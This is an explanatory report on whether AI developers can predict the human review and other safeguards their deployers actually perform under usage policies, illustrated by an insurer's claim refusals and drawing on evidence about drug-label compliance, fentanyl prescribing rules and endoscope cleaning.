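# Can AI developers anticipate the oversight their customers will actually perform?

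## What do AI developers expect their customers to do, and what would it mean to anticipate it?

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama are families of such models. The company that trains one seldom decides how it will be used. A hospital may use it to summarise patients' notes, a toy maker to give a doll a voice, and an insurer to sort claims. Because the company cannot be present where the model is used, it asks its customers to help keep the model safe by having a person check outputs before they take effect, telling people that AI is involved, filtering content and watching for failures.

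Other industries have long relied on people outside the company to use their products safely. Drug companies count on doctors to follow the label, makers of medical devices count on nurses to clean them as the manual directs, and carmakers count on drivers to watch the road while the car steers. When these companies claim a product is safe, they are partly predicting how other people will use it. For AI, the practical question is whether a developer can know in advance how much of the expected oversight its customers will perform.

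### The supply chain and its documents

The upstream developer is the company that trains a foundation model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the business, public body or person that uses the model in a product or in its own work. The end user is the person who encounters the finished product, such as a patient, a claimant or a child with a talking doll. There can be other companies between the upstream developer and the deployer. For example, an insurer might buy its claims software from a specialist firm, which accesses the model through a cloud provider, which has its own contract with the upstream developer. A deployer-side safeguard is a protective measure that the upstream developer expects the deployer to carry out.

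Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use the narrower term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's foundation model, whether by training it further or by building software around it that extends what it can do. The term excludes businesses that use a model unmodified, though they are also deployers. The paper's explanation of why the work is split among several companies applies to both groups. Upstream developers are unlikely to have the capacity or sector knowledge to adapt a model to every use, or to be able to predict the risks of every modification. The downstream firm may lack the access or information that the upstream developer has for finding the risks in what the firm has built.

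Developers communicate their expectations down this chain through documents. A usage policy sets contractual rules on what customers may use the models for and which safeguards they must add, and it is usually the only one of these documents that binds the customer. A model card describes a model, its test results and its known weaknesses. A system card does the same for the model together with the protections around it. Developer guides give practical advice, such as how to attach a content filter or build a product for children.

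### What Anthropic requires for high-risk uses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out in some detail what it expects customers to do. Its *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another firm's app. One part of the policy is a long list of prohibitions. Another part sets guidelines for particular products. A public chatbot, for example, must disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each chat or in the interface. A third part, the high-risk requirements, calls for continuing work by people Anthropic does not employ.

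Anthropic's requirements apply to recommendations in eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and decisions on legal status or disputes. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in its field, a licence if the law requires one for the activity, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer also remains responsible for the result. This is a demanding version of human review, in which a person examines an AI output or action before it takes effect and can change or stop it. However, Anthropic does not define "meaningfully", set a minimum time per case, or ask the deployer to keep a record of the review.

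When someone receives advice or is the subject of a decision based on a high-risk recommendation, the deployer must also tell them clearly that AI helped produce it. The deployer does not have to name Claude or Anthropic.

The rules are different for hardware that acts on a model's outputs without human approval and could injure someone: vehicles in shared spaces, presses and lifts, equipment that handles hazardous energy or chemicals, devices that dose or cut the human body, fire and emergency systems, and industrial plant. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine at work and halt it at any moment. If that person steps in, or the link to Anthropic's service drops, the machine must shut down or stay in a safe condition. Limits on speed, force, temperature, dose and the like must be built into the equipment itself or into a controller that works independently of the model's output.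 A robot arm whose own controller caps its force stays under the cap whatever the model outputs and however tired the operator is. A claims office has no equivalent safeguard, so somebody has to review each recommendation attentively.

These duties have not always been this broad. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) applied its high-risk requirements to use cases with "an elevated risk of harm", without further limit. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published that August, narrowed the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses, a change the company described as a clarification. The current version drops that limit and applies to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation".

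Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026, the date given at the top of the document. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had announced that date on October 8. The day the policy took effect, Rijo (2026) told marketers in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the changes now applied and that journalism was no longer on the high-risk list.

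The change of scope affects any forecast of compliance. Under the 2025 wording, a firm that sold résumé-screening software to employers could argue that the requirements did not apply to it because it dealt only with businesses. It can no longer argue this, but the firm and the employer are now both "users" in Anthropic's sense, and the requirements don't specify which of them must supply the reviewer, so each may assume that the other has done it. Anthropic also revises the policy every year, so a measurement of how many customers complied with last year's rules describes a different group of customers with different duties.

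### An insurer and its refusals

Suppose an insurer uses a model to read the 10,000 claims it receives each month (the figures here are invented). The model recommends paying 8,000 in full, paying 1,000 in part and refusing 1,000.

Anthropic classes deciding an insurance claim as a high-risk use, but it waives human review, where the law permits, for a few decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the individual. Paying a claim is one of these decisions, but paying only part of it is not. So the insurer may pay the 8,000 claims automatically but must have a qualified person review the other 2,000. On the plain wording, the waiver lifts only the review requirement, so all 10,000 claimants should still learn that AI was involved.

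It makes sense to draw the line there. An insurer has every reason to look for claims it paid by mistake, because they cost it money. When it refuses a claim by mistake, the claimant bears the loss and may not know enough to object. Anthropic has in effect asked for the check where the deployer has the least reason of its own to perform it. A check does the most good there, but that is also where a developer should be slowest to assume that it happens.

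The insurer also decides for itself whether the requirement applies. Anthropic exempts the application of a fixed rule that leaves the model no judgement about the individual, so a refusal because the policy lapsed in March may need no reviewer. It also exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation. The requirement therefore doesn't apply if the model summarises the file and an adjuster (the employee who settles claims) then decides, but it does if the model writes "refuse" at the end of its summary and the adjuster signs. Two insurers with the same software can classify their use differently in good faith, and a third might choose whichever classification is more convenient.

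The same insurer would face different rules if OpenAI were its supplier. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including insurance, without human review. They make no exception for favourable decisions. Whether the 8,000 payments need a reviewer depends on whether paying a claim "materially affects" a person's consequential interests, and a cautious lawyer could conclude that it does. OpenAI also requires "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional in tools that give other people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, but it leaves the builder to decide what involvement is appropriate.

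Google's policy is closer to Anthropic's in which decisions it covers, but it requires less oversight of them. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars customers from letting a model make automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" in insurance and similar domains without human supervision. This covers decisions to refuse a claim but not decisions to pay one. Supervision is a looser requirement than review, because a manager who watches a dashboard of refusal rates arguably supervises the model without reading any claims.

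Meta's case is different because deployers can download its Llama models and run them on their own machines. In the Llama 4 model card, Meta says that developers "should perform safety testing and tuning" suited to their application before deploying it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces this sentence in *Developer Responsibility for Safety Testing*, and its machine-written commentary adds that the card sets no minimum standard for such testing. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.1 also forbids deployers to withhold known dangers of their AI system from end users. Meta cannot monitor a model that runs on an insurer's own servers. When customers use its hosted service instead, Meta reserves the right to monitor them, by machine or by human reviewers, according to the terms in ConductAtlas' *Meta right to monitor use for compliance*.

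Even a developer that hosts its model can see only part of how its customers oversee it. Anthropic has a Safeguards Team that monitors use and can warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer. The team can see a claim file going in and a recommendation to refuse the claim coming out. The adjuster's review, if there is one, happens afterwards in the insurer's own software, and Anthropic may never receive any information about it. OpenAI used to require more from developers before launch. The changelog at the foot of its policies records that it reviewed apps in early 2022. In October of that year OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI would not have learned from registration whether an adjuster reads the file, but it would have learned that there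 was a claims office to ask about.

### Three meanings of "anticipate"

A developer that counts on its customers' oversight might mean that it can predict the overall compliance rate, such as the share of insurers that review refusals when told to. A survey or an audit of a representative sample could estimate that share, and experience from similar industries might give a first guess.

Or the developer might mean that it can predict which deployers will fail. This is harder, because knowing the average failure rate is not enough. A forecaster who knows that one driver in ten does not wear a seat belt cannot pick out those drivers from a list of names. To predict which insurers will skip the review, the developer would need to know something about each one that correlates with skipping it, such as its size, staffing, or past behavior.

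The developer might also mean that it knows whether a check works when someone performs it. The measure of this is the catch rate, the share of harmful cases that a safeguard stops when it is in place. An insurer can review every refusal and still let most of the wrong ones through if its adjusters agree with the model out of habit or cannot see from the file what the model got wrong. To detect this, somebody has to measure how many wrong recommendations the reviewers stop, because counting the insurers that perform the review will not reveal it.

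The overall share of wrongful refusals stopped is the sum of *w* × *c* × *k* over all insurers, where *w* is one insurer's share of all the wrongful refusals the model recommends across insurers, *c* is the fraction of that share the insurer reviews, and *k* is the fraction of the reviewed ones that its reviewers stop.

A developer could measure the compliance rate perfectly and still not know what share of wrongful refusals review stops. Suppose 90 of 100 insurers review every refusal and the other ten review none, so the compliance rate is 90%. If reviewers stop 60% of the wrongful refusals they see, and wrongful refusals are spread evenly across the insurers, review stops 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of all wrongful refusals. If the ten insurers without review are instead large and careless and account for half of all wrongful refusals, review stops only 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If wrongful refusals are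 spread evenly but reviewers stop only 10% of those they see, the figure is 9%.

What a developer needs to know depends on what it is deciding. An average may be enough to estimate the total harm from thousands of small deployments, where no single failure matters much. It is of little use when one deployer's failure could be a disaster, because the developer then has to know about that deployer. A developer deciding whether to require human review at all should want to know the catch rate first.

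### The steps between an instruction and a working check

Between a sentence in a usage policy and a wrongful refusal that somebody stops, several things have to go right. For the insurer they look like this:

1. The instruction is received. It has to get past the cloud provider and the software firm to the insurer, and within the insurer to the people who run claims. A policy on the upstream developer's website is available to all of them, which is not the same as having reached any of them.
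2. Someone reads it. The person who accepts the terms may work in procurement and never meet an adjuster.
3. Whoever reads it understands it. They have to see that a partial payment needs review and a full one does not, and they have to form some view of what "meaningfully" asks of them.
4. The insurer resources it. At fifteen minutes a case, 2,000 reviews take 500 hours a month, the work of three or four full-time adjusters. At one minute a case they take about 33 hours. A manager who budgets for the smaller figure has largely settled what the review will be, probably without thinking of it as a decision about safety.
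5. The adjuster performs it, on this claim, with the others waiting.
6. The review is effective: the adjuster notices that the refusal is wrong and overturns it.

If each of the six steps had a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would succeed about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). These numbers are only illustrative, but a safeguard can fail about half the time without any one step looking bad. It also matters which step a researcher measures. Surveying managers about whether they have a review procedure measures roughly the fourth step, and logs of an adjuster opening the file measure the fifth, but neither measures the sixth.

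The sequence describes how an instruction produces a safeguard, but some safeguards exist without the instruction. An insurer that has never opened the AI developer's policy may still have adjusters read every refusal, because a regulator expects it or because the insurer has always done so. The sequence may therefore understate how much review takes place. The best guide to this additional review may be the habits of the insurance trade, about which an AI company has no special knowledge.

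### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish such a sequence on paper from what happens in an office. In his 2014 book *Safety-I and Safety-II*, Erik Hollnagel, a Danish researcher on industrial and patient safety, calls the first "work as imagined", the picture that designers, managers and regulators have of how people do a job. He calls the second "work as done", what people do under the conditions they face. French-speaking ergonomists had earlier made a similar distinction between the task that managers prescribe and the activity that workers carry out.

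Hollnagel argues that whoever writes a procedure cannot foresee every condition in which people will have to follow it, so people adjust it by reordering, shortening or adding steps. These adjustments are usually why the work gets done, though sometimes they are why it goes wrong. On this view, a gap between instruction and practice is normal rather than a sign of rule-breaking, and finding one does not by itself establish that anybody is less safe.

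Anthropic's requirement contains a picture of this sort, in which a qualified person who knows the field reviews each refused claim, has time to do so, and feels free to overrule the model. A manager with such a picture can at least visit the claims office and compare the two. An upstream developer has to imagine the work of a great many offices, most of which it will never visit and some of which it does not know exist.

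Suppose one of the insurer's adjusters approves forty refusals of small windscreen claims in ten minutes, because she has handled hundreds and knows the clause by heart, then spends the whole afternoon on one house fire. This may be a good use of her time, even if it appears to break an instruction to review every refusal meaningfully, and the fire may be the only case that day that the model got wrong. But the model may also have been misapplying the windscreen clause since its last update, in which case she has just approved forty mistakes. The log would look the same either way, so someone would have to recheck the forty files to find out.

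## How often do doctors depart from the instructions on medicines?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine for particular conditions, patients and doses. The maker prints these on the label, with warnings and any tests the doctor should order. A doctor, not the maker, chooses the patients, and under the learned intermediary doctrine US courts generally hold that a maker has met its duty to warn once it has warned the doctor. A drug company's position is therefore somewhat like an AI developer's, since it writes instructions for professionals it does not employ. Prescriptions and laboratory tests leave records, so researchers have been able to compare the instructions with what doctors do.

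### One prescription in five

Off-label use means prescribing a medicine for a purpose, patient group or dose outside its approved label. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of the use of common drugs in US doctors' offices was off-label. They used a 2001 commercial survey in which 3,500 physicians reported on their patients for two consecutive workdays each quarter, which gave about 404,000 encounters (Dartmouth Medical School, *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA*, 2006). For the 100 most-used drugs and 60 others, they checked each pairing of drug and diagnosis against the FDA's approvals, then looked up the evidence for off-label pairings in a standard drug compendium.

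They found little or no scientific support for 73% of the off-label uses (95% confidence interval, 61% to 84%). Those uses accounted for about 109 million prescriptions a year, or 15% of all prescriptions in the estimate.

Off-label rates for individual drugs can differ widely from the average. The FDA had approved gabapentin for seizures and for pain after shingles, but doctors prescribed it off-label 83% of the time. A maker who had assumed the average rate would have been wrong by a factor of about four. The data are also about 25 years old, although researchers were still quoting the 21% figure in 2025.

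Vijay, Becker and Ross (2018) found a lower rate for US psychiatry in *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs*. In national survey data from 2012 and 2013, 12.9% of the visits they studied led to an off-label prescription. To count conservatively, they included only adults with a single recorded diagnosis, in case a diagnosis missing from the form might have justified the drug. This excluded patients with several diagnoses, whose treatment may be the most likely to depart from a label. The figure is therefore better read as a minimum than as evidence that off-label use has declined since 2001.

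Vijay and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predict an off-label prescription, and found only weak predictors. The odds were 6% higher with a psychiatrist than with another kind of clinician, and 12% higher for patients with three or more chronic conditions. These differences are too small to identify off-label prescribers in advance.

China's Physician Law, enacted in August 2021, permits off-label use on four conditions: no effective or better treatment is available, evidence-based medicine supports the use, the patient consents, and the hospital has reviewed and approved it. Liang and Cai (2025), in *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)*, gathered 28 studies of what hospitals did next. One study found that in the obstetrics department of a Lianyungang hospital, the share of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell between the first half of 2021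 and the first half of 2022, from 30% to 9% among inpatients and from 8% to 2.5% among outpatients.

That is a big improvement, but it comes from one department with no comparison group. Elsewhere, hospitals often had not set up the procedures the law calls for. Of 415 hospitals surveyed in Guizhou province, 63% required patients' consent for off-label use and 48% had an internal review procedure. Liang and Cai found no survey that measured whether doctors met the condition that no better treatment be available, and no judge who had considered that condition. Across the studies of general prescribing, the off-label share ranged from 2% to 86%, depending on the hospital and department.

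### Off-label use is a poor measure of failure

These rates do not count mistakes. Off-label prescribing is lawful in the United States, and a doctor may have good reasons for it. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trends and off-label use of botulinum toxin type A in Chinese neurological practice*, examined 9,561 prescriptions from the neurology departments of 49 hospitals. The off-label share rose from 26.5% in 2016 to 41.8% in 2023, in spite of the new law. Yet for 90% of the off-label prescriptions, at least one randomised trial supported the use. The most common off-label use was for cervical dystonia, an involuntary twisting of the neck, which is an approved use in the United States. The same injection for the same complaint can therefore be a departure from the label in Beijing and compliance with it in Boston. (A single trial is a lower bar than the one Radley's team set, which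 probably explains some of the distance between this 90% and their 27%.)

Labels can also lag behind practice because drug makers have little incentive to update them. Dartmouth Medical School noted that the studies needed for a new approval are slow and costly.

Sometimes doctors and patients know things about a drug that its label does not reflect. Frost, Okun and colleagues (2011), in *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*, studied reports from PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients record their treatments. The FDA approved amitriptyline as an antidepressant in 1961, but only 9% of the members who gave a purpose for taking it were treating depression. Of the 220 members on the drug who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that can cause excess saliva, 88 were taking it for one of its side effects, a dry mouth. Among off-label users,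 52% rated the drug at least moderately effective, compared with 40% of those taking it for depression, though these were volunteers' own impressions and only 70 of the ratings came from people treating depression.

Doctors' knowledge can also be one-sided. Chansky, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*, interviewed 35 cancer specialists and 35 primary care physicians, 63 of whom prescribed off-label. About two-thirds of these 63 had never seen data that counted against an off-label use. When the interviewers showed the physicians a summary of an unfavourable study, most said they would be less likely to prescribe the drug for that use. Prescription records don't show whether a doctor who departs from the label knows more or less than the drug's maker.

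### Blood tests after a warning

Skipping a safety test is harder to defend than prescribing off-label, which usually reflects a judgement about the patient. A doctor who never orders a blood test may not have thought about it. Monitoring is also closer to what AI developers ask of deployers, because it is a repeated chore that guards against a harm most patients will not suffer.

In 2003 the FDA required second-generation antipsychotics, the newer drugs for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, to carry a warning about diabetes. The labelling recommended glucose tests for patients at particular risk. Around the same time, the American Diabetes Association and the American Psychiatric Association recommended glucose and lipid (blood fat) tests for everyone starting one of these drugs.

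Elaine Morrato of the University of Colorado Denver and her colleagues studied some 109,000 patients in three states who were on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Before the warning, 27% of patients starting an antipsychotic had a glucose test and 10% had a lipid test. Afterwards, glucose testing did not increase, and lipid testing rose by less than two percentage points, a change that The Hospitalist described as clinically insignificant. The team also followed about 200,000 patients starting albuterol, an asthma drug that doesn't call for either test, and 11% of them had a lipid test, about the same share as among patients starting antipsychotics.

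The warning does seem to have reached doctors, because they changed which drugs they prescribed. Olanzapine, which carries a higher metabolic risk than some of its rivals, saw its share of new prescriptions fall by about 20% a year over the warning period. Doctors apparently found it easier to switch drugs than to add a test to their routine. A maker that tracked only sales would have concluded that its warning was working.

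Later studies found similar results in young people. *Metabolic Monitoring for Youths Initiating Use of Second-Generation Antipsychotics, 2003–2011* reports that testing rose slightly after the associations' guidelines came out in 2004, but the rise did not last. In *Glucose and Prolactin Monitoring in Children and Adolescents Initiating Antipsychotic Therapy* (2018), 14% of patients had a glucose test in the month before they started treatment, but only 0.9% had one then and in each of three follow-up periods. A safeguard that consists of a series of checks can fail almost completely even when a fair number of people perform the first one.

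The rate also depends on how researchers count. *Screening for cardiovascular risk factors in adults with serious mental illness* (2015) reports two very different figures for lipid testing from before or around the time of the warning. In insurance claims from 1998 to 2003, 9% of patients with schizophrenia had a test within a six-week window around the first prescription. But 51% of outpatients in Baltimore told interviewers in 2000 that someone had checked their cholesterol in the past year. The longer period explains part of the difference, and patients' memories may explain some of the rest.

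More than twenty years after the warning, many patients still go untested. Kaoser, Lavergne and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Rates for Metabolic Syndrome in Adults Treated With Atypical Antipsychotics*, used health records covering all of British Columbia. Of the adults who took these drugs in 2018/19, 34% had none of the recommended tests within the recommended periods, compared with 39% in 2021/22. These figures may understate the problem, because the researchers counted a patient as monitored after any one test from a list that included a complete blood count, which doctors order for many reasons.

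Patients who saw their family doctor more often, or who had other illnesses, were more likely to have a test. The review *Antipsychotic Misuse* (2025) likewise attributes missed monitoring more to how much contact patients have with health services than to what prescribers know. It adds that psychiatrists and family doctors may be unsure which of them is responsible for the test.

Kaoser and colleagues left one antipsychotic, clozapine, out of their study because it requires much stricter and more frequent testing than the others.

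### The fentanyl programme

The makers of fast-acting fentanyl had far more control over prescribers than a label provides. Their lozenges, tablets and sprays deliver the drug, a very strong opioid, through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them for sudden surges of pain in cancer patients who are already opioid-tolerant, meaning they have taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer. Micrograms can slow breathing enough to kill someone without that tolerance.

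Education alone had already failed, as an FDA briefing for its advisers (2018) describes. The lozenge Actiq came to market in 1998 with a risk programme meant partly to keep it from patients without opioid tolerance, and Fentora followed in 2006 with a similar plan. By 2008 the agency had reports of deaths among people taking the drugs for migraine or back pain, and doctors were prescribing Fentora to growing numbers of patients without tolerance.

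The FDA then required a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that makers must run as a condition of selling a drug. The programme for all transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl products, the TIRF REMS, began in March 2012. Doctors had to complete training and become certified before they could prescribe to outpatients. Pharmacies also needed certification, and doctor and patient had to sign an agreement. At most pharmacies, a computer check run through the insurance claims network blocked a prescription if the doctor had not enrolled or the agreement was overdue.

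The computer did not check whether patients were opioid tolerant, so the programme relied on the doctor's word. Doctors originally had to declare on the form, "My patient is opioid tolerant." Some doctors and the makers objected that this restricted clinical judgement, so in November 2013 the FDA replaced it with a weaker declaration that the doctor understood which patients count as tolerant. A customer who accepts an AI developer's usage policy makes a similar declaration, about the rule rather than any particular case.

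Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, obtained 4,877 pages of FDA files under freedom-of-information law, including the makers' yearly surveys of about 300 prescribers. The FDA and the makers had agreed to count 65% correct answers as adequate understanding. Prescribers did much better than that on the central point, that patients without tolerance must not have these drugs. The table compares the share of prescribers who knew this with the share of patients who, according to prescription records, had no tolerance.

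| Assessment | Prescribers who answered correctly | Patients without opioid tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 83% | not measured |
| 24 months | 80% | not measured |
| 36 months | 82% | not measured |
| 48 months | 85% | 51% |
| 60 months | 88% | 35% to 55%, depending on the product |

The last row covers the same years of prescribing, which the makers had split by product. For the 48-month analysis, the FDA's briefing gives 42%, but Rollman and colleagues report 51% (12,916 of 25,322 patients). Meanwhile, the makers' system for catching violations relied largely on reports and calls to the programme, and it had recorded no prescriptions to patients without tolerance. The makers had removed no doctors from the programme for inappropriate prescribing.

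The table does not quite prove that doctors knew the rule and ignored it. Only about 6% of the prescribers the makers contacted completed the survey, for which they were paid $125, before it closed, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest. The 15% who did not answer correctly at 48 months could also, in principle, have treated half the patients. Prescription records can miss opioids that a patient received in hospital, which is one reason to check the method, and the FDA asked the makers to do so in 2017.

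Prescribers' answers about another use of the drugs are better evidence that some of them knowingly departed from the label. At 48 months, 34% said they prescribed the drugs for chronic pain in patients without cancer, which is off-label. Their main reasons were that the drugs worked, that they worked fast, and that other medicines had failed. At 60 months, the makers instead asked a new sample what the label allowed, and only 22% were wrong or unsure about whether it covered this use. If the two samples were comparable, at least 12% of prescribers were departing from an instruction they understood. FDA reviewers had wondered whether they were seeing "a knowledge deficit or a disagreement with how these medicines should be used", and they were probably seeing both.

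The programme still seems to have helped. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing*, examined 2010 to 2014 claims from Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. Before the programme, 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share dropped by about a fifth when the programme began and then fell by about 2% a month, which would have left it well below 20% by the end of 2014.

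This is hard to reconcile with the makers' 51%, but the two analyses defined tolerance differently. The makers counted patients as tolerant only if they had filled a prescription for at least seven days of sufficient opioids immediately before the fentanyl. Fleischman and colleagues accepted a high enough average dose over any of several periods of up to 90 days. Their analysis also included a comparison with earlier years, which the makers' lacked, so it is the better guide to whether the programme changed anything, though not necessarily to how many patients were at risk.

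In December 2017 the FDA concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal. It announced stricter rules in March 2019, a month after Rollman's study appeared (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*). The rules took full effect in March 2021, nine years after the programme began (FDA, *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021*). Doctors must now document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and outpatient pharmacies must check for changes in tolerance each time they dispense the drug. Patients also enter a registry (FDA, *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*). The FDA told the makers in a letter that the registry was needed because the existing data were not sufficient to monitor harm to patients.

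### What a manufacturer could have predicted

A drug company's best forecast was that doctors would keep doing what they had been doing. For glucose tests, this would have been almost exactly right, because the testing rate barely changed after the warning. A fentanyl maker in 2011 knew that two earlier programmes had failed to keep the drugs from patients without opioid tolerance, and could reasonably have expected such patients to be a substantial minority under the new programme. The makers could not have learned this from the knowledge surveys, whose results were reassuring every year.

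Predicting how doctors would respond to the new rules would have been much harder. In the Medicare data, total prescribing of the fentanyl products fell by 27% when the programme began, then started to climb again about a year later. The share of prescriptions going to patients without tolerance fell and kept falling, while the share going to patients without a cancer diagnosis, 72% over the whole period, showed no significant change. Both restrictions were on the same label, and a maker could not have worked out from the programme's design which one doctors would take more seriously.

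A maker also couldn't easily have predicted which doctors would depart from the label. The number of doctors prescribing the drugs fell and stayed low even as prescribing recovered, so the remaining prescribers each wrote more prescriptions on average. If a maker relied on doctors, the results would have depended heavily on this smaller group.

A company may also have little desire to forecast accurately, because it earns money from off-label prescriptions too. Cephalon, which made Actiq and Fentora, asked the FDA in 2007 to extend Fentora's approval to patients without cancer, and the agency's advisers voted 17 to 3 against. Cephalon also made modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, and Frost and colleagues note that the FDA had issued warnings and fines over the drug's promotion for unapproved uses.

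With fentanyl, though, the makers had less need than most companies to predict what doctors would do. They had a register of every certified doctor and enrolled patient, and they could buy the prescription records. They could also have tested the forms and training on a few hundred doctors first, as makers of some non-prescription medicines test their labels on shoppers. The FDA asked for an analysis of patients' opioid tolerance in August 2015, more than three years into the programme, and the makers delivered one before the end of the year.

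## Are devices used, cleaned and supervised as their makers instruct?

Unlike prescribing, cleaning a medical instrument often leaves no record beyond a tick on a form, and a driver's attention to the road may leave none. Finding out whether people follow the maker's instructions therefore requires observing them or investigating infections and crashes afterwards. Regulators and researchers have done both for endoscopes and Tesla's Autopilot.

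### Cleaning endoscopes by hand

An endoscope is a flexible tube with a camera that doctors pass into the body, often through the mouth. Hospitals reuse endoscopes, so staff must "reprocess" each one between patients, following the maker's instructions for use. The steps include brushing out its channels and washing, rinsing, disinfecting and drying it.

Ofstead and colleagues (2010), in *Endoscope Reprocessing Methods*, observed staff cleaning and disinfecting endoscopes at five sites. Every site had written procedures, and the staff agreed that most of the recommended steps were important. Yet they completed every required step for 1.4% of the endoscopes when they cleaned by hand and left only the disinfection to a machine, compared with 75.4% when a machine did the cleaning as well.

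A single omission counts as a failure, so the first number can be very low even when staff perform most of the steps. Staff who performed each of twelve steps 70% of the time, independently of the other steps, would complete all twelve about 1.4% of the time (0.7¹²). The machine does better partly because it leaves people fewer steps to miss, but this still benefits the next patient.

Staff may also have had physical reasons to cut the work short. Most reported problems such as pain, stiffness or numbness, and their discomfort eased after the machines arrived. *Ensuring patient safety during cystocopy* (2025), a study of bladder endoscopes, attributes missed brushing to time pressure.

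Reprocessing an endoscope correctly is hard even for someone who is trying. *Patient safety and reprocessing* divides the job into 76 subtasks and reports that none of 24 people new to the procedure could do it correctly. Trained staff would presumably do better. The test needed only 24 people, so a maker could run a similar one before selling the instrument.

Staff sometimes do more than the maker asks. *EVOTECH® endoscope cleaner and reprocessor (ECR) simulated-use and clinical-use evaluation* describes the first machine sold in the United States that was labelled as making manual cleaning unnecessary. In 2007 a doctors' society and a nurses' society cautioned their members not to stop washing and brushing endoscopes by hand until independent studies had confirmed the machine's abilities. A maker that predicted its customers' behaviour from its own label would have missed this advice, which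 may have influenced them more than the label did.

### The duodenoscope infections

A duodenoscope is an endoscope for treating the bile and pancreatic ducts, and US doctors use one in more than 500,000 procedures a year. On older models, the maker permanently glued a plastic or rubber cap around the tip to protect the patient from its metal edges. The cap also kept staff from reaching some of the crevices where tissue and fluid collect.

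In autumn 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention alerted the FDA to a possible link between duodenoscopes and infections with drug-resistant bacteria. These infections occurred even though investigators had confirmed that staff were following the makers' instructions, according to the FDA's *Infections Associated with Reprocessed Duodenoscopes*. This cast doubt on the makers' assumption that their cleaning procedure worked. The makers had also assumed that hospital staff could carry out the procedure, but nobody had good evidence on that.

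In October 2015 the FDA ordered Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax, the three companies selling reusable duodenoscopes in the United States, to each run two kinds of study, which it described in a 2018 statement. In the sampling studies, laboratories would culture samples from cleaned duodenoscopes to see what microbes remained. The human factors studies would assess trained hospital staff on how well they followed the cleaning instructions.

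The companies were slow, and in March 2018 the FDA sent all three of them warning letters for failing to provide enough data. They finished the initial human factors testing that November, three years after the order, according to RAPS, a professional society for specialists in regulation. By December they had collected at least 10% of the samples for the other studies, while the FDA had planned on 50%.

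The results went against both assumptions. The FDA (2019) reported from the Fujifilm and Olympus studies that staff often had difficulty understanding and following the instructions, and so could not complete the cleaning. *Novel water-based automated endoscope cleaning process vs conventional manual cleaning* (2025) cites FDA surveillance studies as showing that people perform more than 60% of manual cleaning tasks improperly. These findings cast some doubt on the 2013 confirmation. The hospitals with outbreaks may have been more careful, or investigators may have checked too briefly to notice what a formal test would have revealed.

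The table gives the final sampling results from the FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* (2022). "High-concern" organisms are those more often associated with disease, such as *E. coli*.

| Maker and model | Cap | Samples with high-concern organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Olympus TJF-160F/VF | Fixed | 6.6% (56 of 850) |
| Pentax ED-3490TK | Fixed | 6.0% (48 of 794) |
| Olympus TJF-Q180V | Fixed | 4.1% (35 of 859) |
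| Fujifilm ED-580XT | Disposable | 1.1% |

Before all these results were in, the FDA had decided that better instructions would not be enough. In August 2019 it asked the makers to abandon fixed caps and told hospitals to start moving to duodenoscopes that were fully disposable or had disposable parts. Its own advisers were less sure and recommended concentrating on training and oversight and avoiding mandates, as Ann Ferriter of the FDA reported that November (Ferriter (2019), in *Reducing the Risk of Infection from Reprocessed Duodenoscopes*). They thought there was too little evidence that the new designs reduced contamination. They also considered ordinary disinfection adequate for a properly cleaned duodenoscope, but noted reports that people were not cleaning them properly.

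Some evidence supported the advisers. The FDA noted in April 2019 that reports of patient infections had peaked in 2015 and then declined, after safety measures to improve cleaning techniques. But MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported three deaths, 45 infections and 159 cases of contamination related to inadequate reprocessing in the five and a half months to the end of March 2019.

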